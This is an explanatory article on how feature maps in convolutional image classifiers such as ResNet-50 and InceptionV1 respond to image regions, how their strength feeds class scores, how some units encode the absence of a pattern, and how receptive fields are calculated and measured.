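# Which Image Regions Activate a Feature Map, and How a Map's Strength Affects the Classification Score

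## From an image to feature maps to a class score

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a list, such as 1,000 kinds of object or 365 kinds of place. Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through a long sequence of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly one pattern is present at each place in the picture. The last layer combines the final feature maps into the category scores, and the network predicts the category with the highest score.

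Explaining a prediction requires finding which parts of the image activated a given feature map and how much that activation contributed to the class score. For one map and one class, a stronger activation contributes more when the learned weight connecting them is positive. The common rule of thumb that stronger maps contribute more does not work for ranking different maps, because each map has its own weight for each class.

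### Filters and feature maps

A computer stores a colour picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is stored as 150,528 numbers.

A filter turns such numbers into a map by multiplying and adding. *Convolutions for Images*, a page of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a small example. The input is a 3 by 3 grid holding the numbers 0 to 8, row by row, and the filter is a 2 by 2 grid holding 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the upper-left corner, the filter covers the inputs 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the sum of the products is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. One step to the right the sum is 25, and the two positions in the row below give 37 and 43. These four sums, called activations, form the feature map. A real layer usually adds a learned constant, the bias, to every sum.

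A filter also has depth. As Fleuret explains in *Convolutions*, it spans all the grids of its input at once and slides only across rows and columns, so one filter always yields one flat map. A 7 by 7 filter on a colour picture has 7×7×3 = 147 weights. If the first layer has 64 filters, it produces 64 maps, and each filter in the next layer computes a weighted sum over all 64. Patterns in later layers are therefore combinations of patterns from earlier ones. Fleuret calls the output grid an activation map, and many authors call it a channel.

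Between layers, most of these networks apply ReLU, a rule that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a filter with two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour. On a white picture with a black vertical band, the result is 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. After ReLU, only the white-to-black edge remains. An activation of zero can therefore mean that the pattern is missing or that its opposite is present.

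Training sets the filters, starting from random numbers and adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's error. Dive into Deep Learning demonstrates this with the edge filter. Given only the picture and the desired output, training adjusts the filter's two random weights to about 1.04 and −0.93 in ten rounds.

Two settings determine the size of a map. Padding is a border of extra values, normally zeros, around the input, which lets the filter sit centred on edge pixels. Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation* gives the rule for an input of side $n$, a filter of side $k$, padding $p$ and stride $s$:

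$$\left\lfloor \frac{n + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

A 7 by 7 filter with stride 2 and three pixels of padding turns a 224 by 224 image into a 112 by 112 feature map, since a stride of 2 halves each side.

Zero padding can create patterns in a feature map that are not in the image. For example, if a 3 by 3 filter of ones slides over a uniform image of ones with a one-pixel border of zeros, the activations are 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners.

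### One picture through ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is the network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built with 50 layers of weights. It remains in use: *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) reports that it did better overall than three other networks at picking star clusters out of images of the Andromeda galaxy. For a single 224 by 224 colour picture, the data has these sizes on the way through:

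| Step | Size of the data | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Colour picture | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First layer: 64 filters, 7 by 7, stride 2 | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| Max pooling, stride 2 | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 |
| Second stage, 3 blocks | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
| Third stage, 4 blocks | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
| Fourth stage, 6 blocks | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Fifth stage, 3 blocks | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
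| Global average pooling | 2,048 averages | 2,048 |
| Last layer | 1,000 class scores | 1,000 |
| Softmax | 1,000 probabilities | 1,000 |

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of a map. From the second stage on, each stage halves the maps' height and width and doubles their number, so the network loses detail about where a pattern is but can detect more distinct patterns. The final stage produces 2,048 maps with only 49 positions each. Neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart in the original image, but each one depends on an area much wider than 32 pixels.

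The blocks in the table each contain three layers of filters: a 1 by 1 layer that reduces the number of maps, a 3 by 3 layer that combines neighbouring positions, and a 1 by 1 layer that raises the number of maps again. Sixteen blocks of three layers, plus the first and last layers, make up the fifty. Every block also has a shortcut, which adds the block's input to its output, map by map, before the final ReLU. Where the number of maps changes, another set of 1 by 1 filters on the shortcut makes the sizes match. Each of the final 2,048 maps is therefore a running total to which all three blocks of the fifth stage have contributed, rather than the output of one filter. Researchers still treat each map as a single unit, which is fine for most purposes because the last layer receives only the total.

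Global average pooling then replaces each 7 by 7 map with the average of its 49 activations, which is the map's strength. Averaging discards the positions of the activations, and very different maps can have the same strength. A map with an activation of 9.8 at one position and zero at the other 48 has a strength of 0.2, and so does a map with 0.2 everywhere, although the first map's peak is 49 times as high. Strength is never negative because every block ends with a ReLU.

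The last layer has one class weight for each pair of map and class, 2,048,000 in all. To compute a class score, or logit, the network multiplies each map's strength by its weight for that class, adds up the products, and adds a constant for the class. Class weights can be negative.

Softmax turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that class $c$ with score $s_c$ gets

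$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Each class's probability therefore depends on the scores of all the classes. If two classes have scores of 5 and 3, for example, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second score rises to 5, the first class's probability falls to 0.50 even though its score is still 5, so the class score is a better measure of what one feature map adds.

He et al. trained ResNet-50 on 1.28 million labelled photographs and tested it on 50,000 others, averaging its predictions over ten crops of each. Its first guess was wrong for 22.85% of the test photographs, and the right category was missing from its top five guesses for 6.71%. Some strong responses in its feature maps therefore contribute to wrong classifications.

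### The photographs: ImageNet and Places

Most experiments on feature maps use networks trained on one of two photograph collections. One of these, ImageNet, contains pictures of objects. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, but "ImageNet" in a paper on classifiers nearly always means the part used for a yearly competition. Since 2012 that part has had 1,000 non-overlapping categories, with 1,281,167 pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The labels are good, and a hand check of 1,500 test pictures found 5 errors.

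Two features of the collection affect what networks trained on it learn. Of the 1,000 categories, 120 are dog breeds, so a good part of the training involves telling similar animals apart. Each picture also has only one label, whatever else it shows. In the average category, a single labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture, which leaves plenty of background that a network can use as a clue. In 2011 the organisers added a second task, in which a program also has to mark where the object is, to test whether it had learned the object itself or only its surroundings.

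For *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) collected 10,624,928 photographs of scenes in 434 categories, counting as a place any space a human body fits into, including closets and showers. They took candidate pictures from search engines. Paid workers then confirmed or rejected each label. Experiments often use two subsets: Places205, with 2,448,873 training pictures in 205 categories, and Places365-Standard, with 1,803,460 in 365. In ImageNet, "elevator" names an object, while Places has separate categories for the elevator's door, interior and lobby. Scene categories also blend into one another, as a field does into a forest, so even a correct label can be a matter of degree.

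Networks trained to classify scenes are useful for studying feature maps because their labels never name an object. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) found, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, that some units in these networks still respond to particular objects, since scenes consist of objects. A map can therefore represent something that nobody labelled, so its meaning has to be established by experiment rather than inferred from the list of categories.

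### What drives a map and what the map drives

Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle against a house, and one of the 2,048 final maps has high activations near the bottom. One question is what pattern activates this map in general. It could be wheels, anything round, or thin spokes, and finding out takes many pictures. Another question is which pixels caused this particular response. They may be in the front wheel, but a map that responds to wheels in thousands of other photographs may have responded to a round window in this one. A third question is how the response affected the score for "mountain bike".

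The general pattern a feature map responds to and the pixels responsible for its response both concern the map's input, while its effect on the score concerns its output. If someone replaced all the class weights in the last layer and left the rest of the network alone, every activation for the photograph would stay the same, but the map's effect on every class score could change. Even with the existing weights, each map has 1,000 of them, one for each class, so a single response to a wheel can raise the score for "mountain bike", lower the score for some animal and leave a third class's score almost unchanged.

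A large positive weight between a map and the "mountain bike" class means that activity in the map raises that class's score, but the weight doesn't indicate whether the map responds to wheels, handlebars or the forest paths where people photograph mountain bikes.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, describe the same division with two terms from neuroscience. They use "receptive field" for a unit's sensitivity to the input and "projective field" for its effect on the output. (Computer vision papers mostly use "receptive field" more narrowly, for the region of the image that can affect an activation.) Activations reflect only the receptive field. ReLU keeps activations from going below zero, but a unit's effect on the output can be positive or negative, so a highly active unit may lower the score.

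Researchers compared activations with contributions in ResNet-50 by estimating how much each map in selected blocks added to or subtracted from the highest class score for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. At every depth they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer maps than activations were. The estimates depend on the method used to divide a score among maps, and a different method could give individual maps different shares. But when the researchers varied the method, contributions were still sparser across the image than activations, so a map could be active at many positions where it had little effect on the prediction.

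## What pixel pattern makes a feature map respond

A first-layer filter works directly on pixels, so its weights show which pattern raises its activations. A filter in a later layer works on earlier feature maps, so finding its pattern requires tracing its weights back through those maps. In either case, a poor match can produce a strong activation if its contrast is high enough. Some maps respond more when a particular pattern is missing from the image.

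### Match and contrast in the first layer

The sum of products behind each activation is called a dot product. If $w$ is the list of a filter's weights and $x$ is the list of pixels under it, then

$$w \cdot x = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the filter's length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the patch of pixels, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists. The cosine measures the match. It is 1 when the pixels have the same proportions as the weights, 0 when the patch contains nothing of the pattern, and −1 when the patch is the pattern's exact opposite. The filter's length stays the same across the picture, so activations within one map differ only because patches differ in length and in match. The activation is a single number, and it doesn't separate the two.

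A 3 by 3 filter whose columns hold −1, 0 and 1 responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The filter's weights add up to zero, so changing all nine pixels by the same amount, such as subtracting the patch's average brightness, leaves the response unchanged. After that subtraction, the length of the remainder is the patch's contrast. The cosine between the remainder and the filter is the match, which measures how similar their patterns are regardless of contrast. The filter's length is √6, or about 2.45, so the response is about 2.45 times contrast times match.

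| Patch under the filter | Contrast | Match | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint vertical edge, 0.4 to 0.6, in all three rows | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Sharp vertical edge, 0 to 1, in the top row only | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Sharp vertical edge, 0 to 1, in all three rows | 1.22 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| The same edge with the bright side on the left | 1.22 | −1.00 | −3.0 |
| Sharp horizontal edge | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
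| Uniform grey | 0.00 | undefined | 0.0 |

In the first patch, every row holds 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so each row adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, for a total of 0.6. In the second patch, the top row holds 0, 0.5 and 1 and adds 1.0, while the other two rows hold only 0.5 and add nothing. The broken edge in the second patch produces a response two thirds larger than the faint edge in the first, even though only the faint edge is a perfect match.

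If we compared the raw pixel values without subtracting the average, the cosines would be 0.16 for the faint edge and 0.25 for the broken one, because both patches are mostly plain grey, which adds nothing to the filter's response.

Among all patches with the same contrast, the one whose pattern matches the filter's weights gives the highest response, and in that sense the weights are the pattern the filter detects. Contrast varies within a photograph, though, so the strongest activation in a map may mark the place with the highest contrast rather than the one that looks most like the filter. The activation also reveals little about the exact pixels, since this filter gives 0.6 for every patch whose right column sums to 0.6 more than its left column.

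A first-layer filter spans all three colour grids, so colour is part of the pattern too. Most filters in a trained first layer are either striped ones, called Gabor filters, which respond to edges at one angle, or ones that respond to a change from one colour to another.

### Bias, normalisation and ReLU

The bias acts as a threshold. With a bias of −0.8, the faint but perfect edge comes out at −0.2 and the broken edge at 0.2, so ReLU sets the faint edge to zero and keeps the broken one. A positive bias has the opposite effect. With a bias of 0.5, a blank wall gives an activation of 0.5 at every position, although it contains no edge.

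ResNet-50 applies batch normalisation between the filter and ReLU. During training, this step subtracts the map's average over the current group of pictures, divides by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread), and then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the average and standard deviation are fixed. If they are 0.2 and 0.4, and the scale and shift change nothing, the faint edge's response goes from 0.6 to 1.0 and the broken edge's from 1.0 to 2.0, so the broken edge still produces the stronger response. In a trained network, batch normalisation has the same effect as rescaling the filter and changing its bias, so it cannot correct for the contrast of an individual patch.

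Dividing each response by the patch's contrast would reverse the order, giving 2.45 for the faint edge and 1.41 for the broken one, but a standard ResNet has no such step. Vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes a separate average and spread for each position in each picture. This removes some of the effect of overall scale, but it rescales the activations at each position, not the pixels.

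ReLU sets the reversed edge's response in the table, −3.0, to zero, the same output as for the horizontal edge and the grey wall. Networks partly make up for this loss with additional filters. Gabor filters in the first layer nearly always come in pairs of opposite sign, so a reversed edge that one filter misses activates the other. In the next layer, some units have positive weights from both filters in a pair and respond to the edge whichever side is darker.

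### Patterns built from earlier maps

A filter in a later layer computes the same kind of sum, with earlier activations in place of pixels:

$$z = b + \sum_{k}\sum_{p} w_{k,p}\, a_{k,p}$$

Here $a_{k,p}$ is the activation of earlier map $k$ at position $p$ under the filter, $w_{k,p}$ is the weight on that activation, $b$ is the bias, and $z$ is the response before ReLU. When the earlier maps have been through ReLU, their activations are never negative, so a positive weight can only raise the response and a negative weight can only lower it.

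In later layers, however, the weights alone don't show a picture. A weight of 0.7 on map 212 can't be interpreted until someone works out what map 212 responds to. Olah (2020) points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that this is why researchers often display first-layer weights but rarely later ones. Olah's team at OpenAI therefore worked out what the units respond to before interpreting the weights between them. They call a group of units and the weights connecting them a circuit.

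The best-documented example in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. These units, in an early layer named mixed3b, respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves facing one way, and together they cover every orientation.

The previous layer contains simpler units, including line detectors and cruder curve detectors. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each cruder curve detector to each curve detector in the later layer. When the two have the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later unit responds more strongly when the earlier unit is active at many points along that curve. When their orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. When their orientations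 are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve where the orientations agree better.

To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose five positions lie along the arc. At each position, the earlier map with the same orientation has a weight of 1 and the map with the opposite orientation has a weight of −1. The bias is −2.

- A complete matching curve activates the first map at 0.8 in all five positions. The sum is 4.0, and the response is 2.0.
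- A straight line touches the arc at one position and activates the first map there at 0.8. The response is −1.2, which ReLU turns into 0.
- An opposing curve activates the second map at 0.8 in all five positions. The response is −6.0, which also becomes 0.
- A harsh, broken curve activates the first map at 2.0 in three positions. The sum is 6.0, and the response is 4.0, twice that of the complete curve.

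The trade-off between match and contrast can carry over into deeper layers, but it need not be as severe there. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew artificial curves and found that the responses of real units change little with brightness and colour, and far more with orientation.

They also measured one of these units, 3b:379, before ReLU. Its average response was about −200, and it was above zero in only 11% of cases. Weakly positive values came from pictures of imperfect curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Pictures with straight lines or no curves mostly gave values near zero, and the most negative values came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the unit's orientation.

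Drawn curves activated the curve detectors up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to ordinary photographs. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature changed the response by several standard deviations, and the researchers call the units fragile. Corners also activated the units, most strongly where they came closest to the curve the unit detects. "Curve" is therefore a good summary of the pattern, but the set of pixel patches that activate a unit has an irregular boundary.

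In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the traced circuit is how the unit works by writing a short program that filled in the weights of several layers by hand, following their description. The handmade units approximated the trained ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the described mechanism is enough to produce such responses, but it doesn't cover everything in the trained network, where Olah and colleagues found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. The 5 by 5 grids are also a simplification. InceptionV1 computes this step with two sets of filters and a ReLU between them, but the researchers multiplied the two sets together and left out the ReLU.

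Farther into the network, the parts are recognisable objects and their position matters. One unit in a middle layer responds to cars, and its weights favour wheels in the lower part of its input window and car windows in the upper part. Other units respond to dog heads facing left or right. They belong to two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other over three layers. A later unit has positive weights from both pathways and responds to a head facing either way. Olah reports that when the team removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This result supports the interpretation of the weights better than example pictures alone would.

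The car unit also shows why a map may respond to several patterns. In the next layer, the network has no separate unit for cars and spreads the car signal over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units, since cars and dogs seldom appear together. A unit near the end of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that the researchers synthesised to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared feature that could explain all three. A unit can respond to such different patterns because it computes a weighted sum of earlier maps, and any map with a large enough positive weight can raise the total by itself.

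By 2020 the team believed it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, and about 80% of those in the early layers. For most of the network's units, the pattern was still unknown.

These accounts tend to describe an object being assembled from its parts, which makes negative weights easy to overlook. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, note that about half the learned weights in a typical network are negative. They argue that inhibition and excitation play different roles because ReLU sets negative responses to zero. Pushing a response further below zero changes nothing, so inhibition matters where it stops a response that would otherwise have been positive, making the unit more selective. They tested this by disabling inhibitory connections, but their conference abstract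 gives no effect sizes.

### Patterns whose absence raises the response

One early unit in InceptionV1 responds to areas without colour, and almost all its large weights are negative weights from colour-sensitive units. Its response depends on colour being absent, so no part of the picture shows what causes it.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. They say a unit encodes the absence of a concept in a given picture if adding the concept, with everything else unchanged, lowers the unit's activation. A concept here is any family of image patterns that have a common effect on the unit, whether or not people have a name for it.

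They show with a simple construction that a network can detect the absence of a pattern. Suppose an earlier map responds to a spaniel's snout. To detect the snout's absence, a later unit needs a negative weight from that map and some source of positive input. Without the positive input, its response would be zero whether or not the snout was there. The positive input can come from another pattern, the bias, or an average over the previous layer. If setter fur activates another map at 3, with a weight of 1, and the snout map has a weight of −1, the unit's response is 3 for fur alone. It falls to 1 if a spaniel's snout also activates the snout map at 2. The unit therefore responds most to setter fur without a spaniel snout.

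Training can produce the same arrangement. The researchers trained a tiny two-layer network on 20,000 images that each contained 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. Half of the images also contained one green pixel. In the trained network, the "no green pixel" output had a positive weight on a map that responded to red and blue and a negative weight on a map that responded to green. Adding a green pixel to images without one lowered this output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average. The network did not always train successfully, so these results come from the best of five runs.

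For networks trained on ImageNet, they started from the last layer of maps or units. For each map or unit, they found the 100 validation images with the highest average activation and pasted a 48 by 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each, covering less than 5% of a 224 by 224 image. Some patches were random, to show how much pasting any square lowers the activation. Others came from the image regions that had given the unit its lowest or highest activations. The table gives the mean activation over all images and units.

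| Network | Untouched | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG-19, an older convolutional network with 19 layers of weights, a random patch lowered the average by 0.30, while a least-activating patch lowered it by 2.04, nearly seven times as much. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small squares and processes them as a sequence. The part of the network that summarises the whole picture hardly reacted to pasted patches, so the ViT-B/16 row uses the lowest value across the squares instead of an average, and its numbers are not comparable with the others.

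Patch size made a large difference. In VGG-19, least-activating patches of 32 by 32 pixels lowered the average to 2.14, and patches of 64 by 64 pixels lowered it to −0.38. The average can fall below zero only if it is measured before ReLU. In VGG-19, ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so part of the measured drop may never reach the class scores. The ResNet-50 figures come from the last filter layer of a block, before the shortcut adds the block's input, so a negative value there does lower the sum.

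The difference between activations with the least-activating patch and those with random patches was statistically significant in 512 of 512 maps in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. The effect is widespread, but it may not be large in every map, since a small, consistent difference can also be statistically significant. The definition of encoding an absence is also easy to meet. Even the vertical-edge filter meets it, because light in its left column lowers its response. The size of the drop in the table is better evidence than these counts that suppression matters.

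The strength of the effect varied with depth. In ResNet-50, least-activating patches cut activations to roughly a third of the random-patch level in the first block measured and to a fifth in the last. In the two blocks between, they cut activations by about 15% and 25%. The researchers guess that the middle layers may mostly add up patterns that are present, but they did not test this.

A map can also be inactive wherever a concept appears even if the concept doesn't suppress it. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas (2020) gives units labels such as "this and not that", based on whether their active areas overlap with labelled objects. Hesse and colleagues pasted in the supposedly excluded concepts, and in VGG-19 the average was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same maps. The labels describe where a map is active but don't identify what suppresses it.

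In three maps that were important for particular ImageNet classes, features of that class raised the activation and features of related classes lowered it. One map raised the score for border collies and responded less to parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This would help a network separate the many dog breeds in ImageNet. However, the researchers chose these examples by hand. For each map, they picked three of the eight least-activating patches so that the pictures would show one concept. For two of the maps, the full set of eight contained several concepts.

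Suppression also changed some predictions. For each validation image that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the researchers found the most important map and pasted eight of that map's least-activating patches along the border. The prediction changed for 84% of the images, against 8% with random patches. But a patch showing part of another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising above its original value, the prediction changed for 8.2% of the images, against 3.5% with random patches. Most of the 84% therefore came from what the patches added, and the difference between 8.2% and 3.5% is closer to the effect of suppression alone.

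A classifier can also learn to use the absence of a feature as a shortcut. The researchers trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case had a colourful sticker-like patch beside the lesion and no malignant case did. Even when they penalised the network for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion, it recognised only 17% of malignant cases that had the patch, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Adding a second penalty, on the patch's effect on the malignant score, raised this to 43%. That is still poor, so the patch continued to affect the network's classifications.

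Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes an experiment that nobody can do exactly on a photograph. Pasting in a concept covers part of the picture, and removing one leaves a gap to fill, so the rest of the picture never stays quite the same. As a check, they compared pasted patches with cleaner changes in two cases where they controlled how the images were made. With the green pixel, both methods lowered the output to −0.11. With the skin lesions, the output fell from −0.06 to −0.73 when they added the colourful patch in the same way as in the training data, and to −0.98 when they pasted in a region of another image, so pasting overstated the drop.

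## How much of the picture one position in a map can see

An activation in a convolutional network depends on a limited square of the input picture, called its receptive field. The filter widths and strides determine the size of this square. The full square overstates the region that matters, because most of the influence comes from pixels near the centre. In a standard vision transformer, every position can draw on the whole picture from the first layer, and some of the strongest activations fall on plain background.

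### Calculating the receptive field

The calculation keeps track of two numbers from layer to layer. The size $r$ is the width of the receptive field in pixels. The spacing $j$ is the distance, also in pixels, between the centres of the fields of two neighbouring positions. For the picture itself, both are 1. A layer with filter width $k$ and stride $s$ changes them as follows:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k-1)\,j \qquad\qquad j_{\text{new}} = j \times s$$

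Suppose each position in a map covers a width of $r$ pixels in the picture, and neighbouring positions are $j$ pixels apart. A filter of width $k$ applied to that map covers $r + (k-1)j$ pixels, because the first position contributes $r$ pixels and each of the other $k-1$ adds $j$ new ones. With a stride of $s$, neighbouring outputs are $j \times s$ pixels apart. Pooling layers follow the same rule, since each of their outputs also depends on a small window. ReLU, 1 by 1 filters and padding don't change the size of the region covered.

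AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, has five layers of filters (conv1 to conv5) and three max pooling layers. The numbers grow like this:

| Layer | $k$ | $s$ | Receptive field $r$ | Spacing $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 | 4 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 | 8 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 | 8 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 | 16 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 67 + 2 × 16 = 99 | 16 |
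| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 | 16 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 163 + 2 × 16 = 195 | 32 |

Most of the growth comes from the strides. A 3 by 3 filter applied directly to the picture adds 2 pixels to the field's width, but in conv3, where neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, the same filter adds 32. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) lists the same sizes for the five filter layers and pool5 of a nearly identical network. That network's input is 227 pixels wide, so one position in pool5 can depend on about three quarters of the picture's area.

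Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, turn the recursion into a single sum over all layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

This method gives receptive fields 212 pixels wide for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. In all three networks, neighboring positions in the final map are 32 input pixels apart. ResNet-50's field is more than twice as wide as its usual 224-pixel input, so each of the 49 positions in its final map can depend on every pixel.

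When a network has several paths from input to output, its field is that of the widest path. A ResNet has many paths because the shortcut in each block bypasses the 3 by 3 filter. A signal that takes all sixteen shortcuts in ResNet-50 is widened only by the 7 by 7 filters and the max pooling, so the recursion gives it a field of 11 pixels. Each activation in a final map therefore sums signals whose fields range from 11 to 483 pixels.

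Papers define "receptive field" and "effective receptive field" differently. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, derive the same recursion but call the result the "effective receptive field", and use "receptive field" for the filter's window on the previous layer. For Araujo and colleagues, the receptive field is every pixel that can affect an activation, and the effective receptive field reflects how much each of those pixels matters. This meaning of "effective receptive field" comes from Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

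### Why measured fields are smaller

Zhou and colleagues measured receptive fields in two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on Places and the other on ImageNet. They covered small patches of the images that activated a unit most and recorded which patches changed its activation when covered.

| Layer | Calculated (pixels) | Measured, Places network | Measured, ImageNet network | Places as share of calculated |
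|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 | 94% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 56% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 53% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 46% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 37% |

The gap between the measured and calculated fields widens with depth. At pool5, the measured field is 72 pixels square, only about 14% of the calculated field's area. The two networks' average field sizes agree to within two pixels at every layer despite their different training photographs, which suggests that field size depends more on architecture than on subject matter. In the Places network, the reported spread of individual units around the average is 1.6 pixels at pool1 and 20 pixels at pool5. The measurements come only from the images that activated each unit most, so a unit's field on an ordinary photograph could be different.

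Luo and colleagues explain the gap by counting the routes from a pixel to an activation. Take a strip of pixels and three layers of filters, each three positions wide, with every weight equal to 1. The receptive field is seven pixels wide. The number of routes from each of the seven pixels to the final activation is

1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. The central 3 by 3 block contains 9 of the 49 pixels but accounts for 361 of the 729 routes, about half.

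With more layers, the counts approach a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve of statistics. For $n$ layers of equal weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The width of the influence therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field grows linearly. Twenty layers of 3 by 3 filters have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, and the band within two standard deviations of the centre is about 15 pixels wide, or 36% of the field. Eighty layers have a field 161 pixels wide and a band about 29 pixels wide, or 18% of the field.

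The proof applies to stacks without ReLU that use the same weights in every layer. For random weights, Luo and colleagues show that the variance of the influence has the same Gaussian shape. They also tested networks of increasing depth by calculating how much the central output changes when each input pixel changes slightly. The effective field grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, and its share of the full field shrank as the number of layers to the power −0.43. The theoretical exponents are 0.5 and −0.5.

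Training widens the effective field. In a 16-block ResNet that labels the parts of street scenes, it grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150, or 30% of the calculated width of 505 pixels. This is close to the 37% at AlexNet's pool5, but the two studies measured influence differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Shortcuts make the effective field smaller and strides make it larger, so the 30% may not hold for ResNet-50.

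The effective field also depends on the picture. When ReLU sets an activation to zero, a slight change to any pixel usually leaves it at zero, so the calculated influence of every pixel is zero. A different picture could still activate the same position strongly, so Luo and colleagues averaged over many runs.

### Enlarging a map to the size of the picture

To show where a map is active, software usually enlarges its 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels and lays it over the photograph as a heat map. Most software does this by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest activations. This assumes that each activation describes the 32 by 32 pixel square at its place in the grid and that the pattern fades smoothly between squares. The heat map's smooth outlines come from the interpolation and can't show where an object ends, because the map contains only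 49 numbers.

The part of the image that causes an activation can lie well outside the activation's square. In AlexNet's pool5, the square extends 16 pixels from its centre, the measured field about 36 and the calculated field 97. In the photograph of the bicycle against the house, a wheel could therefore cause a bright patch on the wall one cell away. If ResNet-50's effective field were 150 pixels wide, as in the street-scene network, the cause could be more than two cells away.

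The grid may also be out of place. Araujo and colleagues show that when every layer with a filter k pixels wide has padding of (k − 1)/2, the centres of the fields start at the first pixel. Common versions of ResNet-50 use this padding, so the centres in each direction are at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. Enlarging the map to fill the picture puts them at about 16, 48, 80 and so on up to 208, so the heat map is about 16 pixels too far to the right and too far down.

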